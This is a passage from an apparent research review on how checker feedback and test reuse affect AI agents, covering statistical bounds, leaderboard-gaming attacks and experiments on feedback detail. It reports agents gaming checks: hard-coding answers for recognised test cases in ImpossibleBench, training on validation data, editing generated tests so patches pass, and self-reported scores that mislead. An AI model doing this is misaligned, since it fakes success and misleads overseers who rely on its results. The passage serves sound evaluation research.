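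For 5,000 cases, this gives a gap of at most 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. The first figure is slightly more than the 1.9 points for a fixed submission, because the 5% risk of error has to cover all seven improvements. When accuracy is high, a sharper inequality narrows the range further. For an image classifier with a measured accuracy of about 94%, the resulting range for the true accuracy was from 2.5 points below that figure to 2.0 points above it. These guarantees require giving the agent less guidance and stopping it at the seventh improvement, though the research agents that Bertran and colleagues tested found models as good as they did with full scores.

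### What one-bit replies still allow

A better proof can't remove the square root from the counting bound, at least if programs can treat different kinds of cases differently. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves this with another attack.

Suppose the agent sorts station-months into 100 equally common groups, using the last two digits of the station number. It has a plain program that earns half marks on every case. It divides the groups into 50 pairs and, for each pair, submits a variant that earns full marks in the first group, nothing in the second and half marks everywhere else. The checker reports only whether the variant beat the plain program, and from this the agent learns which of the two groups happens to have more cases in the sample.

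After 50 replies, the agent writes a program that does well on whichever group in each pair is larger in the sample and badly on the other. Over all the records, the two groups are equally common, so the gains and losses cancel and the true score is still 50%. In the sample, the gains exceed the losses in nearly every pair, so with 5,000 cases the measured score should be about 54%. That four-point gain is a large part of the 6.2 points that the counting bound allows for 50 one-bit replies.

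In general, Gallego proves an expected gain of at least (σ/8)√(*m*/*N*) on *N* cases, where *m* is the number of groups (up to *N*/4) and σ is how much a variant can gain or lose on a case. That guarantees 0.9 points in this example, and the gains in Gallego's simulations were about 4.4 times higher than the guarantee. The attack needs half as many replies as there are groups, so if *k* bits leak, the gain is of the order of √(*k*/*N*), which matches the counting bound except for a constant factor.

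The key assumption, which Gallego calls "richness", is that a program can recognise which group a case belongs to and behave accordingly. This is easy for ordinary code, which can read the station number, and Gallego found that language models wrote such branches unprompted when searching for faster graphics-processor code. The attack fails if a program can only pick out a few individual values from a huge range in which no value is common. A program that can sort values into broad ranges avoids this problem, because a range can be common even if each value in it is rare.

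### Agents that reuse their own benchmarks

Some agents now modify their own prompts, code or tools, and keep a change if it raises their score on a fixed benchmark. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, identify three ways in which such an agent can keep a change that doesn't really help:

- It picks the luckiest of several candidates in one round.
- It runs so many tests that some succeed by chance.
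- It designs later candidates using earlier results on the same benchmark.

Standard statistical corrections handle the first two, but the third needs something like the transcript count, which Sun and colleagues build into a method called REUSE.

In each round, the agent proposes *K* candidates and REUSE compares each with the current version on the benchmark. It ignores tasks on which the two versions get the same result. For the rest, it calculates how likely the candidate's number of wins would be if each version had an even chance of winning. The candidate replaces the current version only if that probability is small enough. The agent learns which candidate won, if any, but sees no scores and no results for individual tasks.

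How small the probability has to be depends on how many histories could have led to this point. In round *t*, after *p* earlier replacements, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*)·*K*ᵖ of them, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which the replacements happened. REUSE gives each candidate an error allowance of

α / [*t*(*t* + 1) · (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) · C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*^(*p*+1)].

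The allowances for all possible candidates in all possible histories add up to at most α, so with probability at least 1 − α, every replacement in the run is a real improvement.

The standard becomes very strict as the run goes on. Suppose α is 0.05, there are eight candidates per round, and REUSE uses half of each allowance for this test and the other half for estimating the size of the improvement. If a candidate and the current version differ on 100 tasks, the candidate has to win 67 of them in the first round. By round 100, after five replacements, it has to win 94. The developer can lower both figures by screening the candidates on separate development data and testing only the best one on the benchmark. The development data can also provide detailed feedback, including partial matches, without using any of the benchmark's error allowance.

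Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on an agent that repeatedly modified a program for classifying forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds, and they measured real improvement on 50,000 separate examples. The table shows the results for 30 runs with a benchmark of 2,000 examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | Real improvement, in points | Changes accepted per run | False improvements in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
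| Highest benchmark score | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Separate test of each change at the 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% risk divided equally among all possible tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

Keeping the highest score worked about as well as REUSE in the end, even though nearly a fifth of the accepted changes didn't help. REUSE is therefore most useful when each accepted change must be trustworthy, for example because it is expensive or hard to undo. The experiment doesn't show how much REUSE's allowance for adaptive reuse contributed, because the rule that divided the risk equally made no such allowance and also accepted no false improvements. With 10,000 examples, that rule reached 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19.

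### Why real leaderboards have held up better

People have reused test data heavily for years, with much less damage than these bounds allow. In the photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt reran, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, and the public leaderboard scored them on 3,600 cases. If the teams could pool what they learned from scores with five decimal places, the counting bound would guarantee nothing after about 600 submissions. Yet the errors on the real leaderboard were mostly no larger than ordinary sampling error.

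That contest was typical. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in 120 Kaggle competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* reports that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variation.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score and led the public leaderboard. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results, and it finished eighth among nearly 2,000 participants.

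Two retests of well-known image benchmarks support the same conclusion. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for a benchmark of small photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. Newer models lost less than older ones, but they should have lost the most if years of reuse had caused the fall, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from.

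*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the exercise and added ImageNet, a much larger benchmark. The models kept almost exactly the same order on the new tests, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues had already suggested that the lower scores had a different cause, the models' sensitivity to tiny differences between the old and new images. A reused benchmark can therefore rank models correctly even when its scores are higher than the models would get on new data.

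Blum and Hardt suggest that people often behave like the Ladder without knowing it. If they use the leaderboard only to see whether a new model is clearly better than their last one, they ignore the small differences that an attacker would exploit. Bertran and colleagues collect three more explanations from earlier work:

- Most competing models make similar predictions, so a thousand of them give luck far fewer than a thousand separate chances.
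- Many tests have more than two possible answers per question, which makes random guessing less effective.
- People tend to react mainly to recent results or stay close to their first ideas, so they use only a little of the information in the transcript.

Bertran and colleagues' explanation is that successful strategies are short. Someone may see hundreds of scores and still end up with a recipe that fits in one line, such as a standard type of model with a few familiar settings. There are far fewer short recipes than possible transcripts, so a short recipe can't carry much information about the test cases. This is plausible, but the formal guarantee is weak. For a recipe of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, with 5,000 test cases, the bound is still nearly 20 points. Bertran and colleagues accept that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while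 real recipes use only a small part of that range.

It is unclear how far this good record extends to agents. Several of the explanations for it depend on human habits, whereas an agent can write a script that submits thousands of random variations. Automated tuning of model settings is a closer comparison. Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis of such tuning, which found that overfitting was common and usually mild, but occasionally bad enough that the chosen settings were worse than simple defaults.

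### Why the bounds don't cover a single table

None of these bounds applies to the original bicycle task, in which the agent had to reproduce a table of four March counts. The counts aren't a sample from a wider set of cases on which the table could be less accurate, so its only true score is whether the numbers are right. The danger in that task is that the agent could use the feedback to recover the answers.

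A small, fixed set of test cases has a similar problem. Gallego's benchmarks score each program on three chosen configurations. Even if these had been drawn at random, the bound for ten one-bit replies would exceed the range of the score. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that range would take about 530 configurations.

The theory does apply to a developer who uses many tables to improve the agent itself. Each table counts as one case, and the true score is the share of all such tables that the agent can reproduce. If the developer picks 100 tables at random and tests a finished agent on them once, the measured success rate should be within 13.6 points of the true one, with 95% confidence. If the developer instead revises the agent after each of 20 one-bit results on the same 100 tables, that margin grows to 29.6 points.

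## Experiments on whether more detailed feedback helps

Detailed replies give away more of the reference and make a test score unreliable sooner, so a checker should send them only if they help the agent do the task. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) measured how much they help using TextWorld, a program that generates small text-adventure games. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game ran it from the beginning. If the plan failed, the model received a reply and tried again, for up to four plans in total.

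In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The study compared four replies to failures like this:

- *Raw error:* "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." (The numbering starts from zero.)
- *Location and rejected command:* a record giving the position of the failed command and its text, "open chest".
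- *Options added, in prose:* the location, the rejected command and up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point.
- *Options added, in named fields:* the same information as a labelled record.

Two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, played the same 50 games with each kind of reply.

| Reply | Qwen: games solved | Llama: games solved | Qwen: failed first plans repaired | Llama: failed first plans repaired |
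|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 28% | 16% | 6 of 42 | 2 of 44 |
| Location and rejected command | 36% | 18% | 7 of 39 | 1 of 42 |
| Options added, in prose | 70% | 58% | 26 of 41 | 23 of 44 |
| Options added, in named fields | 72% | 58% | 27 of 41 | 22 of 43 |

The last two columns leave out games that the model won with its first plan, before it received any feedback. Without those games, the apparent benefit of the location and rejected command disappears. Qwen solved four more games with that reply than with the raw error, but it was already ahead by three games after the first plans.

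The models knew where the error was whichever reply they received, because the raw error gave the number of the failed command and every retry included the rejected plan. The experiment therefore didn't test whether knowing the location helps. It did show that location alone usually wasn't enough, since the models repaired fewer than one in five failed plans with only that information and more than half when they also had the list of options.

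The list was also close to the answer. In the spork game it included "take spork from type 4 chest", and the model won by putting that command in its next plan. Such a list shows the model which wordings the game accepts and cuts the possible next moves to a dozen, but it doesn't identify the winning one. With the options in prose, only two of Qwen's 50 games ended on an invalid command, compared with 35 under the raw error. But Qwen still lost 15 games, and in at least 13 of them the game had accepted its plan.

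Partial-match feedback gives the location and the rejected value but not the alternatives, and that combination did badly here. Whether a checker can safely add alternatives depends on the field. If a field takes one of a fixed set of codes, the checker can list the valid codes without revealing anything about the reference. In the bicycle table, though, any whole number is a valid count, so the checker would have to choose which numbers to list. A list of a dozen candidates for Castle would have to include the correct value, and the agent could find it within twelve submissions.

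More attempts didn't make up for the missing information. On 15 of the games, Ray and Goyal varied the limit from two to eight plans. With the raw error, Qwen won four games and Llama won two, and raising the limit from four plans to eight didn't change that. With the options in named fields, Qwen reached 12 wins and Llama reached 11.

The models in this study were small, the plans were short, and the game always listed the first 12 options in its own fixed order. The models also couldn't explore a game between plans. An agent that can read files and run experiments before it resubmits may be able to find the alternatives itself once it knows where to look.

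### When naming the problem is enough

Feedback about the location of an error should help more if the model can work out the correction itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested such a case in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had another model plant an error in each answer. The second model might swap cause and effect, replace a name, reverse a condition or delete a crucial detail. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account.

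Gemini 3 Flash, which had planted the errors, and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the flawed answers. They received either no feedback or a message that gave the fix, named the problem or said only that the answer was wrong. The table shows how often the revision removed the planted error.

| Model revising the answer | No feedback | "Wrong" only | Problem named | Fix given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
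| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

Naming the problem gave Gemini about 70% of the benefit of the full fix, and Qwen about half. The two middle columns are based on 400 answers each, so the gaps between neighbouring columns are close to sampling error, but the order is the same for both models. A model that learns that its command deletes every account can restore the condition from general knowledge, but it can't use general knowledge to work out which wordings a particular game accepts.

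A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had removed the error, and its judgments agreed well with human ones. On 1,000 real conversations, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These gains are less certain because the agreement with human judgments was much weaker on those conversations.

The study also helps explain why earlier researchers had found user feedback unhelpful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a judge model to choose the better of two revisions, one written with feedback and one without. For Gemini 3 Flash on the planted errors, the judge preferred the version without feedback in 37.8% of pairs and the version with feedback in 27.2%. Even when only the version with feedback had removed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. Revisions without feedback made more stylistic changes,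 which seem to have swayed the judge. An experiment that scores feedback by such preferences can therefore miss a real benefit. A checker that compares values with a stored reference doesn't have this problem.

Describing the fault helped even more in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026). A model designed furnished rooms from written descriptions, such as a dorm room shared by a tidy student and a messy one. There was no stored correct room to compare against, so a user labelled about ten layouts as good or bad, a language model wrote 50 small checking programs, and a further step kept the more promising programs and weighted their votes. When a layout failed, the binary reply gave only the verdict, while the detailed reply added written reasons from the programs that voted against it.

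The generator had up to ten attempts, and a human evaluator then judged 25 results for each of five tasks. The evaluator accepted 23.4% of the layouts made without any checker, 65.6% of those made with binary replies, and 89.6% of those made with detailed replies. The average number of attempts fell from 6.37 with binary replies to 2.21 with detailed ones.

Detailed replies worked clearly better than binary ones on three tasks and equally well on one. On the remaining task, the evaluator accepted every layout made with binary replies but only 84% of those made with detailed ones. The binary runs on that task averaged 10.0 attempts, so every run used the full allowance. The checker was probably rejecting layouts that a person would have accepted, and the extra attempts did no visible harm.

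An accurate verdict mattered more than a detailed one. Zhang and colleagues also tried a vision model that looked at each layout and wrote criticisms. The evaluator accepted 40.8% of the resulting layouts, far fewer than when the better checker gave only a verdict. On one task, results with the vision model were slightly worse than with no checker, because it approved many layouts that the evaluator rejected.

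Detailed reasons are also less likely to give away the answer for a room than for a table. Thousands of different rooms can satisfy one description, so telling the generator that the chairs face the wrong way doesn't tell it how to build the whole room. The bicycle table has only one correct version, so fully explaining Castle's error would reveal the count.

### Marking wrong cells without the right values

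*In-Place Feedback* has the closest test of partial-match feedback, using logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a grid of houses and attributes such as names, drinks and hobbies, and a set of clues determines every cell. After each attempt, a program pointed out up to four wrong cells. The complete version of this feedback also gave the right value ("the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice"), while the incomplete version stated only that the name was not Alice.

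The study made the same comparison on hard mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. There, a model that could see the answer pointed out the error, with or without advice on how to fix it. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

| Task and model | Rounds of feedback | Before feedback | Error only | Error and correction or advice |
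|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen | 5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 35.6 |
| Logic puzzles, Gemma | 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 42.1 |
| Science, Qwen | 9 | 10.3 | 15.9 | 46.0 |
| Science, Gemma | 9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 27.0 |
| Mathematics, Gemma | 9 | 49.2 | 67.0 | 82.8 |

In mathematics, pointing out the error helped about half as much as pointing it out and advising on a fix. In science it helped about a quarter as much or less, and in the puzzles it hardly helped at all. One plausible reason is that a model can redo a faulty calculation once it has been shown where the error is, but it can't supply a scientific fact it never learned.

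The puzzle figures exaggerate how much the complete replies helped the models reason. Five rounds of complete feedback can supply 20 correct cells, and the largest grids have only 36, so the models may have solved many puzzles largely by copying. The incomplete replies were also weaker than true partial-match feedback. They named at most four errors, so a cell they left out could still be wrong, and the model had no confirmed cells to build on. It is still discouraging that small models without tools solved hardly any more puzzles after receiving up to 20 reliable facts about their mistakes.

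Part of the difficulty is how the feedback is delivered. In an ordinary conversation, every wrong attempt stays in the model's context, and the model may keep returning to it. *In-Place Feedback* instead edited the faulty passage directly, deleted the text that depended on it, and let the model continue from there. With error-only feedback, this raised Qwen's score from 15.9% to 23.0% on the science questions and from 1.7% to 4.9% on the puzzles.

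The study also tracked individual puzzle cells across attempts, using complete feedback. In long conversations, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells, but they became worse at fixing wrong cells that the feedback hadn't mentioned, eventually fixing fewer than one in ten per round. When the researchers cut the conversation down to the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback, two of the three models fixed more of these cells, though the models also lost more correct ones. A checker that confirms correct cells could reduce this trade-off, because an agent could start afresh with a short list of confirmed values and ignore the rest of the history.

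### Written hints from a model that knows the answer

The advice in the science and mathematics tests came from a model that was given the correct answer and told not to reveal it. Researchers have studied written feedback over several turns for some years. *In-Place Feedback* cites studies that found models often fail to incorporate feedback, including MINT, a 2023 benchmark of models using tools and written feedback.

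*Feedback Friction* tested this over as many as ten attempts, using Llama and Claude models from 2024 and 2025. After a wrong answer, the model received one of three kinds of feedback:

- the sentence "The answer is wrong!"
- comments that the model itself wrote after seeing the correct answer
- comments by GPT-4.1 mini, which also saw the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution

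The researchers compared all three kinds of feedback on the Llama models, and scores generally rose with the quality of the feedback. The largest differences were on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. With GPT-4.1 mini's comments, two of the models solved eight more problems than with bare rejections (26.7 percentage points), and the third solved ten more (33.3 points). Guessing can't explain much of these gains, because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

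The models still scored lower than the study estimated they would have if they had acted on all the sound feedback they received. Most of the improvement came within the first two to four rounds, and even the best models then levelled off 15% to 25% below their estimated scores on AIME. Another model classified the remaining failures on four of the tests and attributed 63% to 100% of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback.

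On multiple-choice questions, a model with enough attempts could find the answer by ruling out one option at a time, but the models often returned to one or two options they had already been told were wrong. The researchers tried to prevent this by generating 25 answers at a time, discarding any that had already failed and picking one of the rest at random. Scores improved but stayed below the estimated maximum. The models' resistance to feedback did not depend on how confident the model was, how familiar the subject was or how many steps the problem needed.

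Some failures probably came from a lack of skill. One task asked for five-digit multiplications using the rules of base-16 arithmetic, and no model got more than 20% right after ten rounds. The Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication.

All of these models are now old. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, removed 95.6% of the planted errors in the user-feedback study after one message containing the fix. But those errors were small changes to good answers, and it removed most of them without any feedback, so the result is weak evidence of how newer models handle long corrections to hard problems.

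### How masked hints can still leak

*Feedback Friction* used a filter to stop the feedback model from giving away the answer. The filter replaced the complete correct answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in a message, but left intermediate steps and advice in place. *In-Place Feedback* also masked its messages, and it removed from the edited text any passage that exposed the solution.

A filter of this kind blocks an answer only in the forms it checks for. If the answer is 42, the filter can remove "42" but still allow "six times seven" or "one more than 41". In the bicycle example, it would block "1,530" but might allow "remove 44 trips from your total for Castle". On AIME, the feedback model had a full worked solution, so its advice could include every step except the last without triggering the filter.

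Hints are even harder to separate from answers in programming tasks. *In-Place Feedback* instructs its feedback model not to write out the corrected code, but the example of good feedback in those instructions tells the solver to try every possible split and keep track of the smallest maximum sum. For a short program, that is most of the solution. Written hints direct the model to its error but may also disclose part of the answer, so the gains from them could reflect both.

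It is also much harder to measure how much free text reveals about the answer than how much a set of marks does. Counting the possible replies gives a useful limit for partial-match feedback but not for free text, because even a short hint can be written in so many ways.

A better approach is to test whether the hints work when they shouldn't. *RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this while studying how much of a book a language model had memorised in training. The model tried to reproduce a passage given its chapter title, characters, a summary and its opening sentence. A second model compared the attempt with the original and described any invented events, missing details and inaccuracies, but was told not to quote the text. The cycle could repeat up to five times.

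Duarte and colleagues scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by how many of the original words it contained in the right order. Adding feedback to the system raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.46 for copyrighted books and from 0.51 to 0.62 for books in the public domain. When they examined one model more closely, they found that nearly half the passages didn't improve and that most of the gains came in the first round.

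To check whether these gains came from the model writing the passages from the hints, the researchers ran the system on five books published after the models' training ended, which the models couldn't have memorised and could have reproduced only by using the hints. The models produced at most one matching passage of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) per book, compared with thousands for the other groups of books. The hints had evidently not supplied the wording, although five books make a small control group.

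This control works because a passage has exact wording as well as content. A hint can include the fact that a character leaves by the back door without including the sentence that describes it. A number in a table has no separate wording, so describing it accurately gives away the answer. The rule "describe it without quoting it" therefore protects a table much less than a novel.

The test would still work for tables. Someone could give the hints about the bicycle table to an agent without access to the trip records. If that agent can fill in Castle's count, the hints contain the answer. If it can't, but an agent with the records can, the hints are probably helping with the task.

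### What agents lose when they hear nothing

Withholding all feedback avoids these leaks, but agents then build on mistakes they don't know they have made. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this effect in coding agents. They turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests graded every submission, but the agent never learned the result and received the next request whether or not it had passed.

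The ten models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests. On average, only 51% of the chains ended with code that passed all the hidden tests, ranging from 39% for the weakest model to 67% for the strongest.

After an undetected mistake, the next request was much more likely to fail, partly because hard requests tend to come in a row. To separate this from the effect of the mistake itself, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests starting from the original developers' code, and the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower. Agents building on their own code did nearly as well as on the developers' code when their own had passed the tests, so the extra failures came mainly from the undetected mistakes.

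The agents couldn't supply the missing verdict themselves. An agent whose work passed its own tests was barely less likely to have missed something. Reviews by other models were little better. As reviewers, seven of the ten models accepted 77% to 95% of faulty submissions. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones.

In another run, agents received an outside message after each faulty submission that verification had failed, and they had one chance to repair it. This recovered part of the loss, raising the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Giving agents a fresh start without the message didn't help, so the benefit came from the information rather than the extra attempt.

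The message also added between 47 and 294 model calls per chain. The share of chains in which an agent broke something that had been working rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent told only that something is wrong may change working code while it looks for the fault.

Repeating a bare rejection soon helped little. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, two 2026 models, repaired about 30% of faulty submissions after one rejection and between 54% and 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three bare rejections.

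That result is the best evidence here for partial-match feedback, because the agents were capable, the code came from real projects, and each named test identified a component that didn't match. Unlike the models in the text game, these agents could read and run the code to find out why it failed. Some of the benefit may have come from the names themselves, since programmers often name a test after the behaviour it checks. A name such as "empty file returns zero" shows where the error is and what the correct result is. A checker that hides expected values but prints test names may therefore reveal more than its designer intended.

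Checkers also make mistakes, so Cuadron and Gupta tested how much these matter by having the checker reject some correct submissions at random. In about 98% of these cases, the code still passed after the agent's unnecessary repair. Rejecting a tenth of correct submissions lowered the completion rate by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half removed most of the benefit of feedback.

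## Experiments on whether restricting feedback reduces overfitting

If detailed feedback leads an agent to overfit to a check, less detailed feedback should help its work do better on tests it never saw. Ahmed and colleagues at IBM tested this on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model has to change a project's code so that it passes tests the developers wrote for their own fix. The model doesn't see those tests, so they can serve as a holdout.

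A new bug report rarely comes with a test, so the study used model-written tests for feedback. For each of 449 issues, one existing system wrote a code change (a patch), and another used the bug report to write a test that should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. A patch counted as overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed the developers' tests or broke something that had worked before.

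With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first patch passed the generated test on 229 issues, and 50 of those patches (21.8%) were overfitted. The other 220 issues went into a repair loop of up to 15 rounds, in which the model saw the test and the output from running it, then revised either the patch or the test. After the loop, 22 more patches passed the generated test, but 14 of them were overfitted, which raised the overfitting rate to 25.5% (64 of 251). With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

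This rise is weak evidence that feedback causes overfitting, because Claude had written 50 of the 64 overfitted patches before the loop sent any feedback, and the loop handled only issues on which the first patch had failed, which were probably harder. However, the loop's revisions did make two correct patches wrong. One of the eight correct patches it produced had already been correct, so the net gain was five issues.

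### Hiding the generated test

Ahmed and colleagues then repeated the loop with less information. In one version, they told the model only whether the patch passed and gave it extra hints, such as which line was probably faulty. In the other, they left out the hints.

| What the model received | Claude: overfitted patches | GPT-4o: overfitted patches | Correct patches, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
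| Full test and hints | 14 of 22 | 13 of 22 | 17 |
| Pass/fail and hints | 13 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 10 |
| Pass/fail only | 8 of 14 | 11 of 16 | 11 |

When the model couldn't see the test, fewer patches passed, both correct and overfitted. Across both models, the overfitted share was 61% with the test shown, 71% with the test hidden, and 63% with the hints removed as well.

These samples are far too small to rank the three settings. Claude's 14 of 22 is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 80%, and its 8 of 14 with a rate of 33% to 79%. Some of the passes also came from changing the test. When the test was shown, Claude revised it in 4 of its 22 successes and GPT-4o in 6 of its 22. Both models are old, and newer ones may make better use of a "fail" with no further detail.

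The study's example of the wrong quotation marks, a bug in the Django web framework, shows why hiding a test may not help. The repaired code displayed the placeholder for an empty field whenever it couldn't convert a stored value to JSON. The developers' test included such a value, a dictionary whose key is a pair of letters, and checked that the page showed the dictionary's contents. The generated test had no such value, so the model couldn't have learned of the problem from either the test's full text or a pass/fail result.

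The same limit appears in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026). Depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones. In one set of 55 cases, all of a model's first programs passed the visible tests, so the feedback loop had nothing to correct. Five of those programs still failed the hidden tests.

### Showing the developers' tests

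Ahmed and colleagues also ran the repair loop with the developers' own tests visible to the model. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed those tests, 13 (5.8%) were overfitted, as were 22 of 194 (11.3%) for GPT-4o. These rates are much lower than those measured when the model worked with a poor test it couldn't read, which suggests that the quality of the test mattered more than whether the model could see it.

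Part of that contrast comes from how the study measured overfitting. Once the developers' tests supplied the feedback, they were no longer a holdout, so only the project's older tests could catch a bad patch. Those tests can detect a patch that breaks an existing feature, but not one that fixes the new problem too narrowly. The true rate of overfitting is therefore probably higher than 5.8%. Even with feedback from the developers' tests, the loop solved only about 14 more issues, or 3% of the total.

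Hiding tests does help when an agent might deliberately exploit them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate almost to zero, but it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance, but they could still cheat by writing code that recognised particular test cases and returned the expected answers.

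### One-bit feedback for research agents

Hiding the test hurt results in code repair, but Bertran and colleagues found that restricting feedback barely hurt the results of agents that train machine-learning models. Their agents, all running on Claude Opus, repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and submitted it. The checker scored each submission on validation data, which are examples set aside for comparing models. The agents couldn't open this data. After each run, the researchers measured the results on a separate holdout set.

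The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, classifying photographs, judging whether film reviews were positive, and training a small language model. On each task, three runs received the numerical score of every submission. Another three received one-bit feedback, which showed only whether a submission was better than the best so far. The one-bit runs matched or slightly beat the others on the holdout in all eight tasks.

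However, the runs with full scores hadn't overfitted either. Their validation and holdout results stayed close throughout, even over several hundred submissions on some tasks. The experiment therefore shows that these agents could do without full scores, but it can't show that withholding them reduced overfitting, because there was almost none to reduce. One-bit feedback did add the counting bound's guarantee, and the observed gaps on the five classification tasks, 0.0 to 1.9 points, were well within that bound.

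Bertran and colleagues suggest that one bit was enough because the agents were choosing among very different strategies. If a new type of model raises accuracy by several points, being told only that it is better is nearly as useful as seeing the exact score. On seven of the tasks, the agents also had between 20,000 and 1.28 million training examples, on which they could freely study a model's mistakes. An agent filling in a masked table may have no comparable set of worked answers.

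### Rebuilding a model from a short description

Bertran and colleagues tested whether a fresh agent could rebuild the models from a short description, to find out how much the agents' success depended on the particular validation examples. From the runs with full scores, they took every checkpoint at which an agent had reached a new best validation score. Another agent read the run's record and described the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens. The fresh agent received only this description, the training data and some starter code.

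For example, a description for the film-review task named a standard language model and listed a few training settings. If a model rebuilt from such a short description performs as well as the original, most of the original's success must have come from the strategy itself.

The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, and the third was on CIFAR-10, a smaller one. Doubling the description to 64 tokens left the count at 38.

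The 5% allowance is generous, since a model with 94% accuracy counts as rebuilt if the new one reaches about 89.5%. Bertran and colleagues also gave fresh agents an empty description, and these agents reached 91.1% on film reviews and 79.2% on the census task. The best models from the one-bit runs scored 94.3% and 81.9%, so even agents with no description would have come within 5% of them. The count is therefore a poor measure of what the description contributed on those two tasks.

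The language-model task gives clearer evidence. Bertran and colleagues shortened the description from 64 tokens to 4 and had five fresh agents work from each version. The agents still performed well with 16 tokens but much worse with 8, because the shorter description left out several important settings, including the batch size (how much text the model processes per training step). The fresh agents therefore needed some of what the first agent had discovered, but 16 tokens of shorthand were enough to convey it.

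### When agents can open the validation data

The same agents did overfit in a stress test where Bertran and colleagues made overfitting easy. The agents could read the validation examples and their labels, and were told that validation performance was their only objective. On several tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, or added wrong labels that a model could score well on only by memorising them.

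The agents trained on the validation data, either by fine-tuning their models on it or by mixing it into the training set. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents given a 128-token description couldn't reproduce those gains, and their models' results were much closer to the originals' holdout results than to their validation results. Using a failed rebuild as the test for overfitting correctly flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

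The stress test changed the agents' access and instructions together, and often the data as well, so it can't isolate the effect of each change. Its results still show that a developer who wants to prevent this kind of overfitting should first make sure the agent can't read the validation examples.

Agents that calculate their own scores cause a different problem. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same agent system on 30 past Kaggle competitions. In the first, agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. In the second, a separate program scored every model on the same hidden examples and returned only the score, and the system used another hidden set to choose which model to enter.

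| Who scored the models | Average percentile after 24 hours | Average percentile after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate program, on fixed hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The percentile is roughly the share of competitors that the agents beat. When the agents scored themselves, two more days of work brought no improvement. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame unreliable scores for this, although it looks like overfitting. A model could win because its agent had picked an easy set of examples, and in one case a bug in the scoring code produced perfect scores regardless of the data.

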